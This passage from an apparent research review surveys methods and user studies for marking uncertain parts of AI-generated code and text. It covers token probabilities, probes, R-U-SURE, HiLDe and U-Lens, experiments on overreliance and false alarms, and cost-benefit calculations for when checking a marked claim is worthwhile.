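A developer could build a general edit model from the records of coding assistants, which can log both the code a model suggests and what programmers do to it. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used records of which GitHub Copilot suggestions programmers had accepted or rejected to decide when the assistant should make a suggestion. An edit model would need more detail, because accepting or rejecting a whole suggestion does not show which part was wrong.

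Vasconcelos and colleagues point out a more basic weakness of edit records, which mix corrections with stylistic changes, such as renaming a variable, and contain only the errors that people noticed. If programmers regularly overlook a certain kind of bug, a model trained on their edits will learn to leave it unmarked.

Programmers overlook many bugs. In the assertion experiment, they recognized 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were similarly confident in both cases. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about AI-assisted programming. Only 25% said they read every line of generated code thoroughly before running it, and 73% checked code by running it and looking at the output. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. In interviews for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 of 20 developers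 said that AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by inspection.

Gros and Devanbu avoid this problem by using tests, not people, to decide what is wrong. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes a program for each of 1,775 problems, and software runs hidden tests on it.
2. If the program fails, two stronger models (o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) try to repair it with as few changes as possible. They can see the failing tests and, where there is one, a correct solution.
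3. The software keeps the smallest repair that passes every test. If there is none, it compares the program with the correct solution, or discards the problem if no solution is available.
4. Every token that the repair changes counts as wrong, and so does a token that has new code inserted directly before it. A line is right only if all its tokens are.

The rule about insertions means that the labels also cover some missing code, by marking the place where it belongs.

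Even the smallest repair sometimes changes much of a program. When the stronger models repaired failing GPT-4o programs, they replaced an average of 16% of the tokens in HumanEval+, a set of short exercises, and 46% in LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems. When nearly half of a program has to change, marking individual lines adds little to a warning that the program is wrong. The labels are also somewhat arbitrary, since a programmer can often fix the same fault in more than one place.

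### Comparing ways to predict the repair

With these labels, Gros and Devanbu could test how well different scores predict which lines of a new program will need changing. They compared four methods:

- **Token probabilities:** a line's score is the lowest generation probability of any token in it.
- **Resampling:** the model writes five more versions of the program. A token that survives in three of the five gets a confidence of 60%, and a line gets the average of its tokens.
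- **Self-review:** the model reads its own program, reasons about it and gives each line a confidence between 0 and 1.
- **Probes:** a small classifier learns to predict the labels from the internal activity of a language model as it processes the code. This need not be the model that wrote the code, which matters because GPT-4o's internal activity is not available to outsiders. The probes for GPT-4o's code used one of two small Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

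The table shows results for lines written by GPT-4o, with skill scores calculated after rescaling. The last two columns cover only tasks from popular GitHub projects, the most realistic of the four collections, and use probes trained on the other three.

| | Skill, all problems | AUROC, all problems | Skill, GitHub tasks | AUROC, GitHub tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
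| Resampling | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-review | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Probe, smaller model | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Probe, larger model | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

A skill score of 0.2 means that the average squared error is 20% lower than it would be if every line got the same average score. Suppose 20 lines of a 100-line program need changing. The software marks 20 lines, giving each a 55% chance of needing a change, and gives each of the other 80 an 11% chance. If 11 of the 20 marked lines and 9 of the other 80 need changing, the skill score is about 0.19. A programmer who checked only the marked lines would find 11 of the lines that need changing and miss 9. Checking 20 lines at random would find about 4.

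Forecasters in other fields would be pleased with that score, but a programmer who ships the code still ships the nine faulty lines. For comparison, Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the news site FiveThirtyEight scored about 0.13 on World Cup matches.

On the GitHub tasks, the probes lost most of their advantage, and resampling did best. Gros and Devanbu suggest that probes need training examples similar to the code they will judge. The results for all problems combined may overstate how well the probes work. GPT-4o solved 85% of the HumanEval+ exercises but only 24% of the GitHub tasks, so a probe could gain skill just by recognising which collection a program came from. Self-review worked very well on HumanEval+, with an AUROC of 0.94, but not on realistic code.

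The methods also differ in how much labelled data they need and how much delay they add. Resampling and self-review had negative skill scores before rescaling, so a developer needs at least some labelled programs to rescale these methods' numbers before showing them to anyone. Probes need far more, on the order of a thousand examples, but add little delay. Resampling can run in parallel with the first answer if there is enough computing power, while self-review has to wait until the code is finished.

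Probes may detect something more general than bugs. A probe trained only on code separated true from false answers in ordinary language with an AUROC of 0.72, though its probabilities were badly overconfident until the researchers rescaled them.

In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) also labels lines by repairing failed programs, but trains probes on the internal activity of the open models that wrote the programs. In the best settings, these probes distinguished working programs from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.90. They were much worse at finding the faulty lines in a mixture of working and failing programs. But when the program was already known to be wrong, the best probe's three highest-ranked lines included a faulty one 81% of the time.

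Klassert therefore proposes screening whole programs first and ranking lines only in the suspicious ones. A failed test could also do the screening. Programmers would then see marks when they know there is something to find, which should reduce false alarms on working code.

Fine-grained confidence scores may also help operators judge changes to existing code. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested 14 models on program repair, repair of security flaws and code refinement. The fine-grained scores had lower calibration error than scores for the whole output, possibly because a few local edits often determine whether a revision is correct.

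### Marking regions by expected usefulness

Hidden tests define exactly what a program should do, but a programmer's request often leaves choices open. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) accounts for this by treating each program the model might have written as one the user might want. It labels regions of a suggestion "SURE" or "UNSURE".

The software samples several programs and uses one as the suggestion. For each of the others, it finds the edits that would turn the suggestion into that program. It then estimates how useful the suggestion would be to someone who wanted that program, with and without certain regions marked, and chooses the marks that make the suggestion most useful on average. In one of the paper's examples, adding marks made the suggestion more useful for every sampled program except the one identical to it, for which the marks made it less useful.

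A simplified calculation for one piece of code shows how this works. The values are invented:

| | Code is what the user wants | Code is not what the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Left unmarked | +1 | −4 |
| Marked | +0.7 | −1 |

Marking code takes a little of the programmer's time for checking when the code is right, but greatly reduces the loss when it is wrong. If eight of ten sampled programs agree with the code, leaving it unmarked is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average, while marking it is worth 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, so the software marks it. If the penalty for a missed error were 1.2 instead of 4, leaving the code unmarked would be worth 0.56 and the software would not mark it.

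The cut-off for marking code depends on how much harm an error would do. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead chose theirs to equalise the amount of marked text. The harm from an error is hard to know in practice, though, and an error that appears in every sampled program will stay unmarked whatever the cut-off.

### Adding alternatives to the marks

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), the closest newer user study, tested an assistant that combines marks with the alternatives and reasons that programmers had asked for. The assistant starts from the model's uncertainty about each token and adjusts it for importance. It takes the model's other candidate tokens at each step and has the model continue each one to the end of the line. A second model then explains how the result differs from the original and rates how much the difference matters. A different variable name gets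 a low rating and a weaker way of protecting passwords gets a high one, so only a handful of important choices are marked. The programmer can open a mark, read short explanations of the alternatives and pick one.

Eighteen people, 16 of them students, did two tasks with this assistant and two with an ordinary one. Both assistants used the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The ordinary one offered up to five complete versions of the code, without marks or explanations. The researchers chose tasks that tend to produce insecure code but did not tell participants to focus on security.

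| | Ordinary assistant | HiLDe |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of security flaws | 3.89 | 2.67 |
| Deliberate security repairs, share of 42 | 29% | 71% |
| Average time before accepting a suggestion | 36 s | 76 s |
| Average time per task | 396 s | 515 s |
| Confidence in the solution (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The 31% reduction in flaws was statistically significant, and participants took about twice as long to consider a suggestion before accepting it. The increase in total time was just short of statistical significance. Running the code would not have exposed most of these flaws, since 70 of the 72 submitted solutions passed the basic tests.

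The password task shows how alternatives can help people who don't know what to look for. Every solution written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely, because all the versions the assistant offered used the same weak method. When a pattern repeated across versions, five participants using this assistant took that as a sign that the pattern was standard or correct. HiLDe displayed stronger methods next to the marked one.

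Alternatives can also give people false comfort. In a task about restricting access to files, many participants chose a safer option that HiLDe offered, but this option still left the code open to one kind of attack. None of them found the complete fix. One participant using the ordinary assistant found it after consulting outside documentation.

HiLDe combined the marks with alternatives and explanations, so the study does not show how much the marks contributed. These additions might have worked as well in a plain list. The study does suggest that a mark is more useful when it comes with a way to act on it, which participants in the two earlier studies had said was missing.

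No published user study appears to have tested marks on code from the leading models of 2026, which often work as agents and write whole changes instead of completing a few lines. Both existing experiments used short tasks chosen because the model was likely to get something wrong, so they don't show whether programmers would keep paying attention to marks if most of the marked code turned out to be fine.

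## Marking uncertain parts of a written answer

A programmer who doubts a marked line of code can often run it, but a reader who doubts a marked sentence has to look it up, ask the model again or rely on what they already know. Marking text has had mixed results in experiments. It doubled the share of people who made the right choice in one experiment, but made no measurable difference to accuracy in another.

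### Two experiments with conflicting results

In the first experiment of *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people used either a language model or an ordinary search engine to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Those with the language model took about half as long and were just as accurate when the model was right. But on a pair where the model tended to give the wrong cargo space, 47% of them chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

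In the second experiment, 120 people used GPT-3 to compare three pairs of cars. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if their generation probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw more probable measurements in green. On the last pair, where the model tended to err, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the group that saw only red marks and 58% of the group that saw red and green.

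The marks helped mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Many participants began by asking for the whole comparison in one question. Without marks, only 2 of 19 such people then asked a useful follow-up question. With marks, 5 of 24 did so on the second pair, where the first answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third pair.

The researchers designed the task so that asking again would work. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so low confidence tended to coincide with the error, and a second question usually produced the right figure. With only two cars to choose from, random guessing would have been right half the time. The model's error had reduced people's accuracy to well below that level, and the marks raised it back to about half.

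In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found no accuracy gain from showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search Google. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it for each word, each reasoning step or the whole answer. Participants' accuracy was 66% without cues, 65% with cues for words or steps, and 62% with one score for the whole answer. These differences were not statistically significant.

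Both experiments used old models and deliberately included many errors, so their figures for people's accuracy do not apply to current systems. The difference in how people responded still needs explaining.

### Words, steps or the whole answer

The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues is one of the few that try to vary granularity, the size of the scored unit. The text of the answers was the same in every group, but the groups differed in more than granularity.

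| Unit | Source of the score | Display | Main differences from no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Generation probability | Red shading, with a slider to hide weaker marks | More agreement with the AI |
| Reasoning step | Verbalised confidence, then adjusted | Diagram of arguments for and against the answer | Less outside checking, less confidence in one's own answer |
| Whole answer | Verbalised confidence | Horizontal bar | Less confidence in one's own answer |

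Participants agreed with the AI 73% of the time with word-level marks and 67% without any cue. With the other two displays, they agreed with the AI about as often as without a cue.

People who saw the step-level diagram opened fewer links and made fewer web searches. The paper's text and table give different rates for link clicks, and one interval in the table extends above 100%, so only the direction of this result is usable. Participants also reported basing their answer on the AI more often with the diagram (74% of cases) than without any cue (68%). One wrote that they had not checked because the AI tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

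That comment suggests that people may have checked less because they could see the reasoning laid out, rather than because the uncertainty scores applied to steps. The diagram partly explained the answer by splitting it into a central claim and the arguments for or against it.

Villavicencio and colleagues defend their design by arguing that each granularity normally has its own method and display, and that forcing one method on all three would have produced displays nobody would use. The experiment is therefore a reasonable comparison of three complete designs, but it cannot isolate the effect of granularity. To do that, researchers could average one set of scores over words, sentences or whole answers, and use the same shading each time.

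*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of granularity, but collected only opinions. In each of two experiments, 104 IBM employees saw an answer containing errors beside a source they could assume was correct. They rated versions of the answer with colours or numbers attached to single terms or to whole phrases. When a term was wrong, a phrase-level mark covered the whole phrase containing it.

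| Average rating (1–7) | Terms | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first experiment | 3.54 | 3.25 |
| Trust, second experiment | 3.15 | 3.53 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.08 | 4.71 |

In the first experiment, granularity made no clear difference to how easy people found checking. The second experiment used different answers with far more marked terms (17 or 39, compared with 10), and Do and colleagues suggest that the number of marks overwhelmed people. The best unit to mark may therefore depend on how many marks it produces.

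Some participants in the medical experiment similarly complained that the word-level shading was "visual noise", though others said it helped them see where to check.

### Rejecting right advice as well as wrong advice

Marks can reduce overreliance by making people doubt everything. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested for this by recording what people did with both right and wrong advice. The 400 participants answered two five-option logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right half the time on the logic questions.

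One group received plain advice. The others received one of three changes meant to correct their reliance:

- **Highlighting:** red on words with a generation probability below about 37%, and pink on those below about 61%.
- **Disclaimer:** a sentence reminding people to verify the advice.
- **Hidden answer:** the reasoning without the final answer, so that people had to work it out.

The table shows results for the logic questions alongside those from the medical experiment. Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, so the levels can't be compared between the two experiments, but the changes within each are informative.

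| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Logic questions** | | |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% |
| **Medical questions** | | |
| No cue | 83% | 52% |
| Word-level marks | 89% | 57% |
| Step-level diagram | 82% | 52% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |

Highlighting cut acceptance of wrong advice on the logic questions by 18 percentage points, but it seems to have cut acceptance of right advice by 14 points. Only the first change was statistically significant. The disclaimer was the only one of the three that significantly improved the ratio of accepting right advice to accepting wrong advice. Bo and colleagues did not correct for running many tests. They warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

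None of the changes significantly affected how many logic questions people got right in the end. Rejecting wrong advice raises accuracy only if the person's own answer was right, and participants had been right only 36% of the time on their own. When they rejected right advice, they always ended up with a wrong answer.

On the jar estimates, highlighting made people less willing to adopt the advice completely. With highlighting, 30% of people adopted helpful advice almost exactly, compared with 47% without it. But when Bo and colleagues counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, highlighting made no significant difference. People who saw highlighted advice seem to have compromised between their own estimate and the AI's.

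Highlighting was also the only change that significantly lowered people's ratings of the advice's accuracy, its helpfulness and how confident it made them feel. On the logic questions, people who saw highlighting gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

Word-level marks had the opposite effect in the medical experiment, where people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Both experiments coloured words red according to generation probability, so the effect of red marks on reliance can vary. Choosing an answer first may have made people more likely to use the marks as a reason to keep it. Bo and colleagues also marked only words whose probability fell below fixed cut-offs, while Villavicencio and colleagues used graded shading that participants could adjust. Neither experiment can show which of these differences mattered.

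Half the medical answers were wrong, so the extra agreement did not improve accuracy. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would have raised accuracy by about 5 points, even though people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How well the marks locate errors

The conflicting results could come from differences in how accurate the marks were, how easily people could check the answers, how hard the tasks were, or how people interpreted unmarked text. Researchers have deliberately varied the accuracy of the marks, but the evidence on the other three factors comes mostly from comparing different studies or from interviews.

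Generation probability suited the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues because they marked only measurements, so a low probability usually indicated doubt about a fact rather than about wording. In the other two experiments, marks could fall on almost any word. Villavicencio and colleagues also chose not to select answers for their good uncertainty scores, since scores in real systems often indicate too much confidence in wrong answers.

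More accurate marks seem to help when people can consult a source. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions about documents from a fictional company. They saw an AI answer and could open the documents with one click. GPT-5 had checked every sentence of the answers against the documents. It flagged all 104 sentences in which the researchers had planted a problem and wrongly flagged 19 of the other 501.

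| Marks on the AI answer | Quiz questions right |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 88% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 87% |

All three kinds of marking were clearly better than none, but the differences between them could be due to chance.

Kamei and colleagues then tested what happened when the marks were wrong. They gave the same people 20 more answers with two-colour marks and reversed the detector's judgements on half of them. Participants got 79% of the questions right on answers with reversed judgements and 90% on the rest. The test was exploratory, used different questions and always came at the end of the session, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

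Marks in real use will probably be less accurate than GPT-5's were on these short, planted errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 automatic flags on answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 (47%) pointed to true hallucinations and 235 were mistakes by the checker. Most of the rest reflected differences between sources.

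Accurate marks may add little for people who have to read everything anyway. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group worked without marks. A second saw marks from a model trained on human error labels, and a third saw marks based on the translation model's own uncertainty. A fourth saw nearly ideal marks, on text that at least two of three other translators had changed.

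No kind of mark made the translators consistently faster, and the human-made marks differed only modestly from the automatic ones. The language, the type of text and the translator's speed mattered more. The study had only three translators for each kind of mark in each language, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

Sarti and colleagues used much the same approach as Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose marks based on other programmers' edits did help people correct code. The results may differ because a translator compares every sentence with the original, whether or not it is marked, while a programmer looking for one bug can save time by starting in the right place.

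### Whether the operator can check

A mark can help an operator find a doubtful statement, but the operator still needs a way to check whether it is true. The experiments offered very different ways to do this.

| Experiment | Way to check | Did marks improve accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, cars | Ask again, with the right figure supplied | Yes |
| Kamei and colleagues, company documents | Open the source with one click | Yes |
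| Villavicencio and colleagues, medicine | Follow links or search the web | No |
| Bo and colleagues, logic and estimation | Own reasoning only | No |

This fits the idea that marks help when a quick, reliable check is available. But the four experiments also used different marks and tasks, and none varied the available check while keeping the marks the same, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

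A simple calculation shows how the quality of the marks and the quality of the check might combine. Suppose *p* is the chance that a statement is wrong, *r* is the chance that a check will reveal an error if there is one, *L* is the loss that catching the error would avoid, and *c* is the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if

$$p \cdot r \cdot L > c$$

Suppose an error would waste 20 minutes and a check takes three. Suppose also that an unmarked statement has a 10% chance of being wrong and a marked one has a 40% chance. If a check reveals 90% of errors, it saves an average of 1.8 minutes for the unmarked statement and 7.2 for the marked one, not counting the time spent checking. Only the marked statement is worth checking, so the mark is useful. If a check reveals only 30% of errors, because the subject is difficult or the sources are confusing, checking the marked statement saves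 an average of 2.4 minutes. That is less than the three minutes the check takes, so the operator would do better to ignore the mark, even if it is accurate.

The difficulty of the questions may partly explain the result of the medical experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted questions that most people could not easily answer from a web search, and many participants who did check still failed to find the errors. One reported carefully verifying the answers and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. Bo and colleagues got different results on two tasks, but the tasks differed in format and length of advice as well as difficulty. None of these experiments tested the same marks on easier and harder versions of one task.

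Asking the model again is also less dependable in ordinary use than in the car experiment. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small study in which people answered questions using ChatGPT's response, then asked it follow-up questions. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, and their accuracy did not clearly improve. A model that has learned a misconception may also repeat it when asked again.

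Showing people the relevant part of a source may work better. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. They were faster with retrieved passages than with the whole document. AI-written explanations also saved time, but they led people to accept more wrong answers. The paper suggests that the whole document may still be better for complex questions, because a few passages can leave out something important. An interface could attach retrieved passages to the parts of an answer it marks as uncertain, but the study did not test this combination.

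### Whether people read unmarked text as verified

If an interface marks uncertain text in red, an operator may assume that the unmarked text has already been checked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring short stretches of text, warns about this assumption. The risk is greatest for errors that the model repeats in every sample, because these stay unmarked.

Interviews suggest that some people do reason this way. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about possible designs for showing an AI's confidence. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several programmers interviewed by Vasconcelos and colleagues had similarly assumed that unmarked code was correct.

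Readers have some reason to trust unmarked claims, even though nobody has checked them. Suppose a text has 30 claims, three of them wrong, and software marks seven claims, including two of the wrong ones. One of the 23 unmarked claims is then wrong, or about 4%, compared with 10% of all the claims.

Whether the marks help overall depends on how the operator treats the unmarked claims. Suppose that an operator reading with ordinary care catches half of all errors in an answer without marks, and that marks raise this to 90% for errors in the marked claims. The table shows how many of the three errors the operator would catch on average.

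| | Skips unmarked claims | Reads unmarked claims with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | – | 1.5 |
| Seven marks, covering two errors | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Seven marks placed at random | 0.6 | 1.8 |

In this example, even random marks do no harm if readers simply give the seven marked claims extra attention, but they do great harm if readers attend to those claims instead of the other 23. An experiment that measures only how people treat marked text would not show this difference.

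The existing experiments offer only indirect evidence about unmarked text. In the medical experiment, word-level marks increased agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. People may have been reassured by words with little or no shading, but Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this explanation. The reversed judgements in the experiment by Kamei and colleagues do not isolate the effect of unmarked errors either, since misleading marks can also do harm in other ways.

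To test whether marks make unmarked text seem safer than it is, an experiment could place the same error in two copies of an answer, one with no marks and one with marks only on other parts of the text. If people missed the error more often in the marked copy, the marks would have had this effect. None of the experiments described here made this comparison for written answers. Behzad and colleagues found a similar effect for single predictions, where people who saw confidence scores followed high-confidence errors more often than people who saw none.

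Colouring every phrase, from red for doubtful to green for well supported, removes the ambiguity about what unmarked text means. Do and colleagues compared this with colouring only phrases that scored below 0.5. In the first experiment, participants found answers with every phrase coloured easier to check than plain text. In the second, this difference was not statistically significant, but participants significantly preferred colour on every phrase to all the other designs.

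These preferences do not show that people would find more errors. The scores in the first experiment were written by hand, and those in the second came from comparing the faulty answer with a correct version, which real software would not have. Almost every design raised trust in the AI system, even though about half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong. Do and colleagues point out that trust rose among people who had already noticed the errors and fell among those who had not, which might mean that the scores corrected both groups. But everyone rated the plain version first, and people who give a very low or very high rating tend to move towards the middle when they rate again.

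Only the car experiment measured decisions when comparing the two approaches. Adding green marks to the red ones raised accuracy on the third pair from 53% to 58%, a difference of about two people. But the wrong measurement was usually marked red, so there was little chance for the green marks to mislead anyone. An error the model was confident about would be marked green, which would encourage people to trust it more than leaving it unmarked would. *SpanUQ* advises designers to avoid any display that implies verification, and colouring every phrase may imply it, even though people like that approach best.

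## Deciding which doubts to show, and what to do with doubtful content

Checking every claim in a long answer can take operators longer than writing the answer themselves, so they have to choose which claims to check. Software can help by showing fewer doubts or putting the most important ones first. It can also remove doubtful content or make it vaguer before anyone reads it.

### When a check is worth making

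The earlier rule that a check must save more than it costs also gives a cut-off. If *L* is the cost of the error, *r* the chance of a fix and *c* the cost of the check, the lowest chance of error that justifies a check is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{rL}$$

Suppose an error would waste 60 minutes, and a two-minute check has a 90% chance of fixing it. Checking a claim is then worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is above 2 / (0.9 × 60), or 3.7%. The two-minute check saves an average of 2.7 minutes if that chance is 5%, but only 1.6 minutes if it is 3%.

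If the error would waste 600 minutes, even a 0.4% chance of it would justify the check. A tool that marks everything below one fixed confidence level doesn't account for how much time an error would waste.

When time is short, the operator should start with the checks that save the most time per minute spent, which may not be those on the most doubtful claims. For example, a two-minute check saves an average of 5.4 minutes on a claim with a 10% chance of a 60-minute error, but 3.6 minutes on a claim with a 40% chance of a 10-minute error.

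OpenAI uses a similar rule for its automated code reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). They want the reviewer to report the possible bugs with the highest values of

$$P(\text{real})\,C_{saved} - C_{check} - P(\text{false alarm})\,C_{false}$$

The last term covers the damage a false alarm does beyond the time spent checking it, such as when a programmer "fixes" working code. If that damage amounted to five minutes per false alarm in the 60-minute example, the cut-off would rise from 3.7% to about 12%.

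### Most marks can be wrong and still be useful

Suppose five of an answer's 100 claims are wrong, and a detector marks 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the true ones. On average, it marks four wrong claims and 9.5 true ones. Only about 30% of the marked claims are wrong, because the answer has so many more true claims than wrong ones.

The table shows how this share changes with the number of errors. The last column uses the same 60-minute error and 90% chance of a fix as before.

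| Errors per 100 claims | Marks | Marks on real errors | Average saving per marked claim checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 67% | 36 min |
| 5 | 13.5 | 30% | 16 min |
| 1 | 10.7 | 7% | 4 min |
| 0.2 | 10.1 | 2% | 0.9 min |

If five of the 100 claims are wrong, checking a marked claim is well worth the two minutes it takes, even though most marks are false alarms. If only one is wrong, checking all 100 would take far more time than it saved, but checking the marked ones still saves time. If only one claim in 500 is wrong, even the marked claims aren't worth checking, so a detector can stop being useful as models improve.

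A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. If it marked half of the five errors and 2% of the true claims, there would be about four marks, 57% of them on real errors. After subtracting the time spent checking, the operator would save 126 minutes on average, compared with 189 at the looser setting. The looser setting is therefore better unless frustration with false alarms leads the operator to check fewer than about two-thirds of its marks.

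### What false alarms do to attention

Research on alarms in other fields suggests that this can happen. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss few critical events. Most of the alarms are then false, and operators may trust them less, respond more slowly or stop responding. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect.

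Evidence is mixed on how strongly people react to the rate of false alarms. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more and the less reliable warning sounds. Some earlier driving studies found that people complied less with less reliable warnings, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. All these warnings demanded a quick reaction, whereas someone reading a report has more time to consider a mark of doubt.

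Trębacz and colleagues chose to let OpenAI's code reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Programmers changed their code after 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. These 2025 figures show that people were still reading the comments, but not what they would have done if there had been more false alarms. Some of the changes they made may also have been unnecessary.

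Checks that run during a model's training don't take up anyone's attention. For these, Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice and accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

### U-Lens: ranking doubts and suggesting what to do

A threshold determines how many doubts the operator sees, but not where to start or what to do about each one. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first studied how people handle doubts on their own. They asked 12 daily users of language models to read a biography, an account of an event and a scientific explanation, all written by the small model Qwen3-8B, and to highlight anything that seemed uncertain.

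The readers' doubts ranged from a single date to a whole passage. Some were about how statements fitted together. One reader noticed that a text said something had been observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. Very precise details made readers suspicious, and so did vague ones. Their next step depended on the kind of doubt:

| What the reader doubted | Typical response |
|---|---|
| A name, date, number or place | Search the web |
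| A vague statement or unfamiliar term | Ask the same model to explain |
| A whole passage | Ask for a new version or a summary, try another model, or give up on the passage |
| A minor point, or one that was hard to check | Ignore it or come back to it later |

Readers wanted to see the most doubtful parts first, with further details only on request and some control over how much the system showed.

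U-Lens follows these preferences. It flags words, sentences and passages that might be wrong, and statements that seem to conflict. It scores the words, sentences and passages by their risk of error, which a small statistical model estimates from the length of the text and Qwen3-8B's uncertainty about the tokens. It scores apparent conflicts by a language model's confidence that the conflict exists. A side panel lists the doubts from highest to lowest score, and the reader can set a threshold to hide the lower ones.

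Selecting a doubt opens a card that describes what might be wrong and what evidence would help. The card also recommends a next step, such as a web search or a question to the model, and estimates how much effort it would take. Readers can ask for shorter or longer cards and say how well they know the subject.

The ranking is only moderately accurate. On test texts in which 19% of the units were unsupported, the risk scores had an AUROC of 0.73, and 0.65 for sentences alone. The scores also do not reflect how serious an error would be. Readers cannot use a score directly as the chance of error, because Mei and colleagues gave right and wrong units equal total weight when training the statistical model. A score of 50% would therefore correspond to a real risk of roughly 19%.

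They then compared U-Lens with simpler confidence cues that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used each version once, on different texts. They had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate but could check only five things in it, using a Wikipedia page, another model, the original model or their own knowledge. They could also put off a decision.

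| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Time per check | 3.5 min | 2.7 min |
| Checks spent on content without errors, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Right judgements about the checked content | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but the evidence that it helped them judge correctly is weak. Nearly everything they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so most of their wrong judgements must have been missed errors. Participants chose the recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they were not simply following instructions.

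The paper's averages also don't fit its 18 participants, who cannot average exactly 1.75 whole checks or be right on exactly 72.5% of 90 judgements. The averages would fit 16 people, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The comparison also can't show which part of U-Lens helped, because the system differed from the labels in its ranking, smaller targets, explanations and suggestions. A ranked list of sentences alone might have saved as much time. The study had no group without cues, and Mei and colleagues did not report how many errors remained in the finished texts. They also excluded nearly error-free texts, so false alarms were probably rarer than they would be with a better model.

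In interviews, 15 of the 18 participants said U-Lens reduced their workload, but eight complained that the cards were too wordy or repetitive. Six worried that jumping between marked items interrupted their reading or made them overlook the rest. One, discussing an error in an unmarked sentence, said "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

### Marking, blurring or removing doubtful content

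Even when marks are well chosen, the operator still has to check the marked content. Some of the programmers who tested marks on code wondered why an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of hiding them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested hiding with 148 IBM employees, who read four ChatGPT biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in the original texts were wrong.

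Each participant saw one of five versions. For the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", one version highlighted the doubtful part about Paris, and another highlighted the reliable part. A third replaced the doubtful part with "[..]". A fourth made it vaguer: "to another country in the 1950s". The fifth left the text unchanged. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

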